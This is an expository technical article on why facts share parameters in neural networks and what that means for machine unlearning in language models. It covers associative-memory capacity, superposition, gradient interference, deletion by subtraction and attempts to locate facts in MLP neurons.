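# Knowledge entanglement in neural networks: why facts share parameters and what that means for selective forgetting

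## What it means for facts to be entangled in a network

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict text, and in doing so learns many facts, such as capitals, chemical reactions and the plots of novels. Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove some of that knowledge from a trained model while keeping the rest. But a model that loses one fact tends to lose or garble others as well. The common explanation is knowledge entanglement, which means that pieces of knowledge share weights or internal representations, so changing one affects the others.

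A database could store the fact that Paris is the capital of France as a row, (France, capital, Paris), which an administrator could delete without touching the row for Italy. A language model has no such rows. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) points out that nobody can cleanly find and delete one contained piece of information in a model's parameters. To remove a fact, engineers can train a new model on data that lack it, but this is often prohibitively expensive for today's largest models.

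People want models to forget things for several reasons. Article 17 of the European Union's data protection regulation gives people a right to have their personal data erased. Many machine learning researchers take this right to cover models trained on the data, though lawyers still disagree about that. Copyright holders object to models that reproduce their work. Facts also go out of date, which *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it* (Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues, 2024) mentions as a motive alongside privacy. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) is mainly concerned with hazardous knowledge, such as how to make chemical weapons or exploit software. It describes privacy as the most workable case because a deletion request names particular data. By contrast, a model that has lost a dangerous synthesis route may rebuild it from the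 harmless chemistry it kept.

### Why there is no record to delete

A network consists of a long list of numbers, called weights, and a fixed recipe for combining them with an input. When the network processes a text, the recipe produces intermediate numbers, called activations, which last only until the processing ends. The weights stay the same from one text to the next. Most language models are transformers, which are stacks of similar layers. Each layer has an attention part, which carries information from one word to another, and a feed-forward part, called the MLP, which researchers often describe as a store of associations.

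In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained small research models on Wikipedia, each with 254 million weights in 16 layers. A vector of 1,024 activations passes from layer to layer. Each MLP layer expands it to 4,096 hidden units, or neurons, and then compresses it back to 1,024, using two matrices of about 4.2 million weights each. The MLP layers therefore contain a little over half of the model's weights. The model computes with nearly all of these weights both when it completes "The capital of France is" and when it answers a question about Italy or photosynthesis.

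Training sets the weights through many small corrections. The loss measures how badly the model predicted the next word, as the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct word. The gradient is how much the loss would change, for each weight, if that weight moved slightly. Training moves all the weights a little against the gradient, then repeats this with the next stretch of text. No step stores a fact in a particular place. A sentence about Paris shifts weights that sentences about Rome and chlorophyll have already shifted, and each weight's final value reflects all those shifts.

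### Distributed representations and catastrophic interference

Researchers described this kind of storage in the 1980s and mostly considered it a virtue. *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) contrasts it with local representation, in which one unit stands for one entity. In a distributed representation, each entity is a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit takes part in representing many entities. Every connection therefore helps store many patterns, and no memory has a separate location. For example, when a network learns that chimpanzees like onions, its estimate of how likely gorillas are to like onions also rises, because the two apes have similar patterns and the changed connections affect both. If the network later learns that gibbons and orangutans dislike onions, the corrections gradually confine the onion fact to whatever distinguishes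 chimpanzees from the other apes.

Hinton and his co-authors saw that this useful spreading and the harmful kind are the same effect. It is called generalization when the items are related, and interference when they are unrelated and the task is only to remember them. Patterns with no overlap would prevent interference, but they would also prevent automatic generalization.

In 1989, Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen showed how severe the harm could be by training a small network on the 17 single-digit sums that involve a one, and then on the sums that involve a two. According to French's 1999 review, *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, correct answers on the ones fell from 100% to 20% within one to five rounds of practice on the twos, to 1% after five more rounds, and to zero by the fifteenth. People in a comparable memory experiment had forgotten gradually. French traced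 the collapse largely to overlap between internal representations. He proposed training networks to use fewer active units per pattern, which reduced the forgetting but tended to weaken generalization somewhat. He also reviews work in which researchers first trained a network on a broad sample from a regular domain, and it then learned new material without catastrophic interference. Language models also start with broad training, but an unlearning step pushes a model away from what its data support, so it is doubtful how far this result applies here.

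### Three things that go by the name of entanglement

Work from the 1980s did not distinguish overlapping patterns from shared connections, and current papers add a third meaning of entanglement. It helps to treat these as three separate relations.

Facts have content overlap when they share entities, imply one another or appear in the same documents, and an investigator can establish this without examining a model. Shah, Hu and Le (2025) measure entanglement this way in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*. They link entities that occur in the same chapter of the Harry Potter novels, giving a graph of 1,296 entities and 35,922 links, and score a question by how close the entities it names are to the central characters.

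Representational entanglement is overlap between the activations that two facts, or two whole domains, produce inside the model. Zhao and colleagues measure it for a retain set $R$ (the data to keep) and a forget set $S$ (the data to remove). With $\phi_i$ for the activation vector of example $i$ near the end of the network, $\mu_R$ and $\mu_S$ for the average vectors of the two sets and $\mu$ for the average over everything, their score is

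$$ES = \frac{\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{i\in R}(\phi_i-\mu_R)^2+\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{j\in S}(\phi_j-\mu_S)^2}{\frac{1}{2}\left((\mu_R-\mu)^2+(\mu_S-\mu)^2\right)}$$

The numerator is the spread within each set and the denominator is the distance between the two sets, so two widely spread sets with nearly the same centre have a high score.

Two facts are parametrically entangled if they depend on the same weights, so that altering the weights behind one also changes the model's answer about the other. The only direct test is to intervene on the weights or neurons and check how the model's answers change.

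Related meaning, similar activations and shared weights often occur together. Facts about Paris and Lyon, for example, concern the same country, presumably produce similar activations and probably depend on many of the same weights. But each can occur largely without the others, and then measuring one is a poor way to estimate the others.

Reversing a fact shows most clearly that two facts can overlap in content without being entangled in other ways. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund et al., 2023) found that training a model on "A is B" does not make it more likely to answer correctly when asked in the order "B is A". Certain training schemes fix this, but *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (2026) found that the reversed fact still lay far from the original in the fixed models' MLP layers, which suggests that the models store the two separately. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language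 Models* (2026) similarly notes that an edit can change the forward association without changing the reverse one.

It is less clear whether the same fact in two languages shares storage. In *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), a model learned a set of facts in English, Chinese and Russian. Unlearning them in English cut the English score by 93 points but the Chinese score by only 9. *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) found that forgetting often carries over in part, and took this as a sign of shared storage. Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, saw sizeable transfer only to languages with similar words. These results best fit an account in which storage is partly shared and partly language-specific. *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning*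 (2026) supports this account with an intervention. Removing a component common to all the languages caused forgetting in all of them, while removing what was specific to one language mainly affected that language.

Representations can overlap without the other forms of entanglement. The two meanings of "bank", a lender and the side of a river, are unrelated, but the shared word gives them similar activations in GPT-2, an early language model. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) reports that switching off the neurons selective for the financial meaning worsened predictions on financial sentences but did not change those on river sentences. Switching off neurons that respond regardless of meaning made almost no difference to either, so these predictions barely depended on the overlap.

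Two facts can depend on the same weights even when their activations do not overlap. Suppose an output is the weighted sum of two activations, with weights 3 and 1. Fact A produces the activations (1, 1), giving an output of 4, and fact B produces (1, −1), giving an output of 2. The two patterns are orthogonal, meaning they have zero overlap, but both facts use both weights. Lowering the first weight by 1 reduces the outputs to 3 and 1. Lowering both weights by 1 instead reduces A's output to 2 and leaves B's unchanged. Changing shared weights to remove one fact can therefore damage another, but whether it does depends largely on the direction of the change.

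In real models, single neurons respond to mixtures of apparently unrelated facts. *The Knowledge Microscope* (2025) gives the intuitive reason that a model often holds more facts than it has neurons. Packing more features into a layer than it has dimensions is called superposition. But a neuron's response to a fact does not prove that the model depends on that neuron for the fact. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls a neuron polysemantic only if interventions on it change the model's behaviour for two distinct concepts.

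### What counts as having forgotten

Unlearning in language models usually means changing a trained model so that it loses specified knowledge and keeps the rest, without full retraining. The data to remove form the forget set, and the data to keep form the retain set. The adjacent set is the kept data closest in subject to the forget set, and researchers often track it separately because it tends to be damaged first. Wybitul and colleagues used every Wikipedia article on biology, about 3.7% of the training text, as the forget set. Articles on medicine, chemistry and the earth sciences were adjacent, and everything else was to be retained. Developers often lack access to the full retain set. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) uses a sample of neighbouring material and some general text as a proxy for it, so the method protects the rest only indirectly.

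Even for a single fact, it is unclear how much a model should forget. If it must forget that Paris is the capital of France, may it still state that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital of France? Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in the position paper *The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs*, use this example to show that "forget this knowledge" leaves a policy choice open. Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, count a fact as forgotten only if no question elicits it, whether direct, reversed or roundabout, and they require the model to retain everything outside the target.

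The strict definition avoids the puzzle by talking about data. Let $\theta^r$ be the model that the same training procedure would have produced without the forget set. Unlearning succeeds if its result is indistinguishable from $\theta^r$. Since training involves chance, the comparison is between probability distributions over models, $P$ for the unlearned and $Q$ for the retrained ones. For every set $B$ of possible outcomes the definition requires

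$$P(B)\le e^{\epsilon}Q(B)+\delta \quad\text{and}\quad Q(B)\le e^{\epsilon}P(B)+\delta$$

When $\epsilon=\delta=0$, the two distributions are identical and the unlearning is exact. Zhao and colleagues note that the only known exact methods for neural networks involve retraining either the whole model or the parts that the deleted data affected. Yoon and colleagues would reserve the word "unlearning" for attempts to meet this standard, exactly or approximately, and would call most methods in the literature suppression or editing.

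The retrained model is a sound reference for the influence of data, but it can still know the fact. If one encyclopedia article on France is deleted, thousands of other pages still name the capital. Even without those pages, a model might work the answer out from related facts, which *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) identifies as a way for apparently erased knowledge to come back. Bogen and colleagues give the example of an image model retrained without any copyrighted picture of Spiderman, which could still draw something much like Spiderman from what else it had learned. In *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement* (2026), image classifiers retrained without the forget set still scored 38% on it for one standard collection of images and 63% for another, while the unlearning method under test scored zero on both. By the retraining standard, the method forgot too much, although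 someone who wanted the knowledge gone might be content with that result.

### The basic objective and its price

The simplest unlearning method, gradient ascent, reverses training by adjusting the weights to raise the loss on the forget set, so the model gives the unwanted answer less and less probability. Barez and colleagues report that gradient ascent alone tends to degrade the whole model, because it disturbs unrelated knowledge along with the target. The loss also has no upper bound, and the procedure includes no way to tell when the fact is gone and further steps only do harm.

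The usual remedy is to train on both sets at once and minimize

$$L(\theta)=L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)-\lambda\,L_{\text{forget}}(\theta),\qquad \lambda>0$$

The first term trains the model to predict well on what it should keep, and the second trains it to predict badly on what it should lose. The number $\lambda$ sets how much the second term counts relative to the first. Variants of this objective are called GradDiff and NegGrad+, and many later methods refine it. If the two sets depended on separate weights, the terms would not compete and $\lambda$ would hardly matter. In practice, a larger $\lambda$ produces more forgetting but also more collateral damage, which is known as the retain-forget trade-off. Researchers plot this trade-off as a curve by running a method at many settings, and compare models or methods by their retain loss at an equal level of forgetting.

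Peleg and colleagues show that unlearning can damage knowledge unrelated to its target. They used GradDiff to make a small Llama model forget the Challenger disaster of 1986, and after training on an existing data set it no longer answered any of the direct questions. It also got worse at questions that only shared a word with the topic, such as the depth of the Challenger Deep in the Pacific, where correct answers fell from 70% to 42%. On questions that only shared the form of the direct questions, such as how many seconds after the starting gun Usain Bolt finished the 100 metres, correct answers fell from 36% to 6%. A measure of content overlap would have rated both kinds of question safe, because neither concerns the shuttle.

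A model may score low on the forget set because it has lost the knowledge or because it has only stopped expressing it. In a relearning test, researchers try to tell which by briefly training the unlearned model on some of the forgotten material, or on something unrelated, and checking whether the rest returns. If it returns much faster than a model without that history could learn it, the weights still held most of it. The idea predates language models. French describes a "savings" measure that Hetherington and Seidenberg borrowed from the study of human memory. By this measure, networks that seemed to have completely lost what they first learned could often recover it after very little retraining. Later work found cases of deeper loss. Quick recovery is common in language models, and Barez and colleagues cite studies in which a small amount of harmless, unrelated training restored hazardous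 knowledge.

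## Theory: how weights store many facts and why changing one moves others

Relearning tests suggest that a model can stop outputting a fact while its weights still hold most of it. A linear associative memory, a single matrix that stores pairs of vectors, makes it easier to see how this can happen. Teuvo Kohonen described it in 1972, and researchers now use it to model MLP layers. It is simple enough that we can calculate how many facts it can hold and how changing one affects the others.

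### Storing pairs in one matrix

Let each fact consist of a key $k_i$, a list of $d$ numbers standing for a question such as "capital of France", and a value $v_i$, another list of $d$ numbers standing for the answer. Every vector has length 1. To store the pair, multiply each number in the value by each number in the key. This gives a $d\times d$ table called an outer product, written $v_i k_i^\top$. The memory is the sum of these tables over all $n$ facts:

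$$W=\sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i k_i^\top$$

Almost every fact adds something to almost every entry. To look up fact $i$, multiply the matrix by its key:

$$Wk_i = v_i + \sum_{j\neq i} v_j\,(k_j\cdot k_i)$$

The first term is the right answer. The sum is crosstalk from the other facts, each of which adds its own value in proportion to the overlap between its key and the query. The memory then scores each possible answer by its overlap with the returned vector and outputs the one with the highest score.

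Suppose "capital of France" has the key (1, 0) and "capital of Italy" has the key (0, 1). These keys don't overlap, so the French query returns exactly the vector for Paris. If the Italian key is (0.6, 0.8) instead, the French query returns Paris plus 0.6 times Rome. If the two cities have orthogonal unit vectors, Paris scores 1 and Rome scores 0.6, so Paris still scores higher by 0.4.

A space of $d$ dimensions can hold at most $d$ mutually orthogonal keys. Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, point out that a matrix with such keys can store only $d$ facts. Storing more than $d$ facts requires keys that overlap, which causes crosstalk.

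Barnfield, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory*, worked out how much crosstalk a memory can tolerate when all keys and values are random. Two random vectors have an average overlap of zero, with a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt d$. The score of a wrong answer is a sum of about $n$ terms. Each term is the product of a key overlap and a value overlap, so its size is about $1/d$ and its sign is random. The terms partly cancel, so the wrong answer's score has a standard deviation of about $\sqrt n/d$, while the right answer scores about 1.

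With $d=1{,}000$, the matrix has a million weights. If it stores 10,000 facts, the crosstalk on each answer's score is about 0.1. The returned vector is mostly crosstalk, which is about three times as long as the answer, but the crosstalk is spread over a thousand dimensions and little of it points towards any one answer. The right answer comfortably beats its strongest competitor, whose score is about $0.1\times\sqrt{2\log 10{,}000}\approx 0.43$ (using the natural logarithm).

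### How many facts fit

As facts accumulate, the strongest competitor catches up with the right answer. Setting its approximate score, $\sqrt{2n\log n}/d$, equal to 1 gives

$$d^2 = 2n\log n$$

Barnfield and colleagues proved that this rough calculation gives the exact threshold as $n$ and $d$ grow. If $d^2$ is above the threshold by any fixed proportion, some matrix almost certainly retrieves every fact, and if it is below by any fixed proportion, almost certainly no matrix does. To retrieve every fact, the matrix must score each fact's right answer above every wrong one. Their proof of the second case shows that with too many facts, a weighted combination of these requirements adds up to zero, so no matrix can satisfy them all.

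For $d=1{,}000$ the formula gives about 46,500 facts. Orthogonal keys would allow only 1,000, so letting keys overlap increases the capacity of the same million weights more than fortyfold. Choosing one answer out of 46,500 takes about 15.5 bits, so a matrix storing that many facts holds roughly 0.7 bits per weight. The formula describes very large memories. A conjectured correction for smaller ones fits the paper's simulations and raises the figure for $d=1{,}000$ to about 67,000 facts.

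The plain sum of outer products cannot reach this limit, and it reliably retrieves every fact only up to about 13,000. Beyond that, most facts are still retrieved correctly, but for a few, crosstalk happens to produce a wrong answer. Barnfield and colleagues correct these errors by reserving some of the dimensions and storing the affected facts there a second time, each with a strength that depends on how far its margin fell short. In the repaired matrix, how one fact is stored depends on which other facts are present.

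Facts can remain well encoded in a memory filled past its limit, even when the right answers no longer rank first. If the million weights stored a million facts, the paper's approximation for the plain sum implies that the right answer would typically still outrank about 84% of its competitors.

### From one matrix to a transformer

An MLP layer also applies a nonlinear step between its two matrices. Nichani and colleagues proved that an MLP with $m$ hidden units can store a number of facts proportional to $md$, up to logarithmic factors. In their construction, the layer returns each stored value in proportion to a power of the key overlap, $(k_j\cdot k_i)^p$. Squaring leaves a key's overlap with itself at 1 and reduces an overlap of 0.1 to 0.01, but it reduces an overlap of 0.9 only to 0.81. It therefore suppresses crosstalk from distant keys much better than crosstalk from close ones.

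*MLPs are Hebbians* (Garcia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) improved the result to the best possible rate, at which $F$ facts need on the order of $F\log F$ weights. Storing one fact in each hidden unit would take far more, about 2,000 weights per fact in the small Wikipedia models of the previous section. With shared storage, capacity grows with the number of weights instead of the number of units.

Garcia and colleagues also proved that such an MLP is mathematically identical to an associative memory over a set of examples, provided that the examples vary enough. The relevant overlap is then between hidden-layer activations, rescaled so that a few directions don't dominate. The matrix model is therefore more than a loose analogy, but the proof does not give an engineer a list of facts to delete, because the same identity holds for any sufficiently varied set of examples.

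Transformers can also store facts in their attention layers. Nichani and colleagues proved that a one-layer transformer can answer every question in an artificial set of facts if it has enough weights in either its attention layer or its MLP. In their experiments, the number of facts a model could learn grew linearly with its total number of weights, and extra weights in one part could largely make up for fewer in the other. So the architecture alone does not determine where a fact is stored.

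In one of their constructions, attention finds the subject and the relation in the text and adds their vectors to form the key. The keys for (France, capital) and (Italy, capital) share the relation vector, so their overlap is about 0.5 even if the vectors for France, Italy and "capital" are all random. Two facts about the same subject with different relations overlap just as much.

### Superposition

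Activations are crowded in the same way when a layer holds more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes a feature, such as the presence of a dog's snout in an image, as a direction in activation space.

"Toy Models of Superposition" describes very small networks trained to compress five features into two numbers and then reconstruct them, with a final step that sets negative results to zero. How many features a network kept depended on how often they were active. When the features were usually active, the network gave the two most important ones their own directions, at right angles, and dropped the other three. When each feature was inactive 80% of the time, the network kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five,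 arranged like the corners of a pentagon.

Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart. When one feature is active with strength 1, the readouts of its two neighbours register 0.31 and the other two register −0.81. The final step removes the negative values. It can also remove small positive ones if the network first subtracts a little from every readout, but *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that this also shrinks the genuine values. The arrangement fails when two features are active together. If the first and third corners are both active, each registers only 0.19, while the inactive corner between them registers 0.62. But if each feature is active independently on a tenth of inputs, any two are active together on only 1% of them, so the network gains more from the extra features than it loses.

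Higher-dimensional spaces have room for far more features, because the number of nearly orthogonal directions grows exponentially with the dimension. Elhage and colleagues warn that it is very unclear which of their findings carry over to real networks. Later theoretical work has mostly been about how wide a layer must be for features to be read back, and what kind of decoder can read them. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* also cites a result that, for certain families of tasks, computing the answers requires more width than storing them.

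Features that are rarely active seldom interfere with each other when the model runs, but this protects them less when someone changes the weights. A weight update persists, so if two facts have overlapping keys, an update made for the first also affects recall of the second, even if the two never occur in the same text.

When two layers each represent more features than they have dimensions, the weights between them also mix many connections together. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) passed 100 features through 20 dimensions and calculated the effective weight from every feature to every other. Some of these weights were useful, and others were side effects of the compression. When they trained a second network from a different random start, the useful weights were consistently positive in both networks, while the side effects were unrelated between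 the two. In a more realistic version, the two kinds of weight overlapped in size, so discarding the small weights would not have separated them. Olah and his colleagues describe the note as very preliminary and express low confidence in its results.

### How a change to one fact reaches another

Consider one layer that turns a key $k$ into an output $y=Wk$. Let $L_A$ be the model's loss on fact A, and let $g_A$ be the gradient of that loss with respect to the outputs. A weight connects one number in the key to one number in the output, so its gradient is the product of the corresponding entries of $k_A$ and $g_A$. For the whole matrix this gives

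$$\nabla_W L_A = g_A k_A^\top$$

This is another outer product, so gradient training writes to the matrix in the same form as the associative memory does. A gradient ascent step of size $\eta$ on fact A adds $\eta\, g_A k_A^\top$ to the weights. When the layer later receives the key of fact B, its output has moved by $\eta\, g_A(k_A\cdot k_B)$. For a small step, the loss on B therefore changes by about

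$$\Delta L_B \approx \eta\,(g_A\cdot g_B)\,(k_A\cdot k_B)$$

Apart from $\eta$, this is the inner product of the two facts' gradients, which researchers have tried as a predictor of ripple effects in real models. Fact B is safe from a small step if either factor is zero. This is why lowering both weights equally in the previous section's two-weight example changed only one fact. The change lay along that fact's key, which had no overlap with the other fact's key.

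As a numerical example, suppose the possible answers are Paris, Rome and Madrid, and the layer outputs the scores that the model converts into probabilities. With the usual loss, the output gradient for each answer is its probability, minus 1 if it is the correct answer. Suppose also that, for every fact below, the model gives the right answer a probability of 80% and each wrong answer 10%. For the capital of France, the output gradient is (−0.2, 0.1, 0.1). The overlaps between keys are invented, following the rule that the keys of facts with a common subject or relation overlap by one half.

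| Fact | Key overlap with the target | Overlap of output gradients | Approximate change in loss, $\eta=1$ | Probability of the right answer after one step with $\eta=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (France, capital, Paris), the target | 1 | 0.06 | +0.060 | 17% |
| (France, largest city, Paris) | 0.5 | 0.06 | +0.030 | 47% |
| (Italy, capital, Rome) | 0.5 | −0.03 | −0.015 | 87% |
| (Louvre, city, Paris) | 0 | 0.06 | 0 | 80% |

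The fact about France's largest city has the same answer as the target and takes half of the predicted damage. The Italian fact improves because lowering Paris and raising the other cities happens to correct it. The Louvre fact also has the answer Paris but is unaffected because its key does not overlap with the target's.

Repeating the step does far more harm because, once the target has fallen to 17%, its output gradient is about four times as long and moves the weights about four times as far. A second step with $\eta=10$ would cut the largest-city fact from 47% to 0.2%. Most of the collateral damage in this example comes after the model has stopped preferring the forbidden answer.

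In this example the Italian fact benefits, but in real models Peleg and colleagues found heavy damage to questions that resembled the forgotten ones only in form. One possible explanation is that their forget set contained many questions with different answers. Repeated ascent might then push the model away from factual answers in general, which would harm every question of the same form.

A full network has many weight matrices and processes many words, so the total effect on fact B is a sum of such products over all the matrices and all pairs of word positions. Two facts can therefore be far apart in one layer and still interfere in another.

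*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) derives the same rule for the opposite operation, teaching a model new facts. Learning that a place called Bergadena is in Greece pushes the model's answer for Milan towards Greece, in proportion to the overlap between the two places' keys. Reversing the sign gives the rule for gradient ascent.

They also consider what happens after many updates. If the new facts have unrelated answers, their pushes on an old fact $h$ partly cancel. The typical size of the total push is then on the order of $\eta\sqrt{S_h/d}$, where $S_h$ is the sum of the squared overlaps between the new keys and the old one. The model forgets the old fact when the push exceeds its margin $m_h$, so roughly

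$$\Pr[\text{forget } h]\approx g\!\left(\frac{m_h}{\eta\sqrt{S_h/d}}\right)$$

where $g$ is a decreasing function. A hundred updates with an overlap of 0.1 give $S_h=1$, and so disturb the old fact about as much as a single update with complete overlap. With an overlap of 0.5, the same hundred updates give $S_h=25$ and a disturbance five times as large. Kaplan and colleagues treat the formula as qualitative, a way to predict which facts will suffer most and not by how much, and their experiments with invented place names showed the predicted order.

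In unlearning, a forget set usually covers one topic, and its answers may point in similar directions. If they do, their effects on a neighbouring fact would add up instead of cancelling, and the damage would grow faster than this formula implies.

The same derivation shows why limiting the overall weight change protects related facts poorly. The size of an update for fact A depends on A's key and output gradient, not on B's key. A penalty on that size therefore restrains an update that damages related facts no more than an equally large one that damages nothing.

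### Deleting a fact by subtraction

Facts can overlap in a matrix and still be separable. In the plain associative memory, someone who knows the key and the value of fact A can compute its outer product and subtract it:

$$W' = W - v_A k_A^\top$$

The subtraction leaves exactly the matrix that would have existed if A had never been stored. It therefore meets the strict definition of unlearning from the previous section, with $\epsilon=\delta=0$, and requires no retraining. It also slightly improves recall of the other facts. In the first example, the Italian query returned Rome plus 0.6 times Paris, and after the subtraction it returns Rome alone.

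Gradient ascent can do the same thing under special conditions. Nichani and colleagues note that one training step produces the plain sum when the loss is the negative of the right answers' scores. If that step started from an empty matrix, an equal step in the opposite direction on fact A then undoes fact A's contribution. This does not work with a language model's usual loss, because its gradient depends on the model's current predictions, which have changed since the model learned the fact.

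Fountzoulas (2026), in *Kathleen Remembers*, tested deletion by subtraction in a small working system that combines a model that reads text one byte at a time with a separate memory of 2,048 numbers. The memory binds keys to values with an operation other than the outer product, but it also adds all the pairs together. Fountzoulas placed five facts among random filler words and asked the model to reproduce the facts, then recomputed one fact's contribution to the memory and subtracted it.

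In texts of 512 bytes, recall was 82.5% before the deletion. Afterwards it was 4.3% for the deleted fact, close to the chance level of 3.8%, and 84.1% for the four others. In texts four times as long, recall after the deletion was 3.1% for the deleted fact and 84.5% for the others. The deleted fact also scored at chance when Fountzoulas read the memory directly, without the rest of the model, so the fact was gone from the memory and not just hidden by later processing. However, the test conditions were easy, because the memory held only a handful of facts from the current text, used keys that never change, and stored none of the facts in weights shaped by gradient training.

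Another way to limit the damage is to choose a change that avoids particular neighbours. The key for France, (1, 0), has a component at right angles to the Italian key, (0.6, 0.8). A change along that component alters the French answer and leaves the Italian output exactly as it was. In a matrix with $d=1{,}000$, this method can fully protect up to 999 other facts. But the keys in a memory holding 46,500 facts point in every direction, so any change to the matrix alters the output for at least some facts. Their answers can still survive, because a small change does not overturn a fact with a comfortable margin. The realistic aim in a full memory is therefore to preserve the other answers rather than every output.

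### What a trained transformer lacks

Subtraction worked in Fountzoulas's system because he could recompute the keys from the text. In a transformer, earlier layers compute the key, and those layers keep changing during training, so the key under which the model first learned a fact may no longer exist. Different wordings of a question also produce somewhat different keys. Garcia and colleagues found that attention delivers only an approximate key to the MLP, and that the error grows with the number of distracting words in the text.

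A modest error in the key can leave part of a fact in place. Suppose an engineer subtracts the answer using an estimated key whose overlap with the true key is 0.8, leaving a fifth of the original signal. In the memory with 10,000 facts, the right answer now scores 0.2 and a wrong answer scores 0.43, so the fact appears to be gone. But the right answer still scores two standard deviations above a typical wrong answer and outranks about 98% of them. A little further training could bring the fact back, which is one possible cause of quick recovery in relearning tests.

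A transformer also stores facts in more than one place. Kaplan and colleagues extend their analysis to a fact spread over several attention and MLP components. Each component has its own key for the fact and adds its share to the final score, so a subtraction in one component removes only that component's share. To remove the whole fact, an engineer would have to know how much each component contributes, which the derivation does not specify.

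Even a component's own weights may not be a sum of separate contributions. In the matrix that Barnfield and colleagues repaired, the strength of each extra entry depended on all the other facts, so subtracting one fact's entries would not give the matrix that would have been built without that fact. Olah and colleagues describe a more extreme case, in which a small network has to double two features but has only one dimension for both. It represents them with opposite signs and multiplies by 2, so a single weight doubles both. No part of that weight belongs to only one feature, so changing it affects both equally, although a change elsewhere in the network might still separate them.

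Garcia and colleagues showed that facts can again be edited cleanly when a transformer has known keys and one storage site. They trained a one-layer transformer around a frozen MLP that held all of its facts about books and their authors. To edit facts, they trained a new MLP on the revised list and swapped it in. With 10% of the facts changed, this method scored 0.999 on a measure that combines success on the edited facts, preservation of the others and correct answers to rephrased questions. The best existing editing method scored 0.550. The swap requires a complete list of the facts to keep, which nobody has for a pretrained language model.

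### Random vectors and real facts

Most of the capacity results assume that keys and values are random, so two facts rarely overlap much. In 1,000 dimensions, the typical overlap between random vectors is about 0.03. In a real model, Kaplan and colleagues found much larger average overlaps between keys for real cities and keys for invented places. The average was 0.71 for names assembled from pieces of real place names, and 0.45 even for meaningless identifiers.

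The plain sum would not work with that much overlap. Suppose all 10,000 keys in the example share a component that gives every pair an overlap of 0.45. Each query then returns its own answer plus 0.45 times the sum of all the stored values. This adds a fixed bonus or penalty to each answer's score, with a standard deviation of about 1.4, while the right answer's signal is only 1. A trained layer has to correct for the shared component, so its weights cannot be a plain sum of outer products.

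The common component may also explain why the meaningless identifiers in Kaplan and colleagues' results caused very little forgetting despite their overlap of 0.45. If most of that overlap lies along a direction common to all keys, training on many facts with different answers would produce opposing changes along it that largely cancel. Interference would then depend on the overlap that remains after removing the common part.

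Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers*, report that the inputs and outputs of real MLPs are off-centre and unevenly spread. Their measure of how easily a set of value vectors can be told apart closely predicted the size of MLP needed to store a set of facts ($R^2$ above 0.97), both for MLPs that they constructed by formula and for trained ones. Recentring and rescaling the value vectors reduced the number of weights needed by a factor of up to 32, though the researchers had deliberately distorted those vectors first.

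Garcia and colleagues replace the assumption of randomness with penalties for crowded keys and crowded values. Doubling either penalty quadruples the number of weights their construction requires. A third penalty applies when crowded keys and crowded values coincide, which seems likely for real facts. For example, the keys for France and Italy are similar, and the values for Paris and Rome presumably are too. The crosstalk then falls on the answers that are hardest to tell apart. The researchers tested these penalties on artificial vectors and left pretrained language models to future work.

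Real facts also share answers, since many cities are in the same country. Nichani and colleagues note that the capacity of a linear memory can drop from roughly $d^2$ facts to as few as $d$ when different subjects have the same answer. Suppose a plain sum with $d=1{,}000$ stores 1,000 French cities. If each city had a different answer, together they would disturb any one answer to a question about Milan by about 0.03. Because they all have the answer France, their combined disturbance to that answer is about 1, as large as the signal for the correct answer, Italy. Kaplan and colleagues also assume in their derivation that every new fact has its own answer. Their data violate this assumption because the same countries recur. They argue that repetition increases the possible disturbance, but that the facts with the most overlap are still at the greatest risk.

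## Looking inside trained models: how far facts can be located

In a memory built from random vectors, almost every fact adds something to almost every weight, but training need not spread facts so evenly. Since 2021, several research groups have reported that trained transformers hold particular facts in small sets of neurons or in a few layers. If they are right, engineers could remove a fact from a model by changing only those parts. The search for these parts is called localization.

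### MLP layers as key-value memories

Most of this work builds on a description of the MLP layer that Mor Geva and colleagues proposed in 2021. Neuron $i$ compares the incoming activations $x$ with a pattern $k_i$ from the layer's first matrix. The strength of its response, $m_i$, sets how much of a vector $v_i$ from the second matrix the layer adds to its output:

$$M(x)=\sum_i m_i v_i,\qquad m_i=f(k_i\cdot x)$$

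Here $f$ is the layer's nonlinear step, and $v_i$ is the neuron's value vector. If one neuron responded only to questions about the capital of France, an engineer could delete the fact by setting that neuron's $v_i$ to zero.

Some value vectors have a recognizable meaning. Multiplying one by the model's output matrix gives a score for every word in the vocabulary, and the highest-scoring words sometimes belong to a single concept. Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, collected hundreds of such vectors from two open models. Switching these vectors off removed the associated knowledge, whereas existing unlearning methods had barely changed them. But a concept covers many facts, so locating a concept is less precise than locating a single fact.

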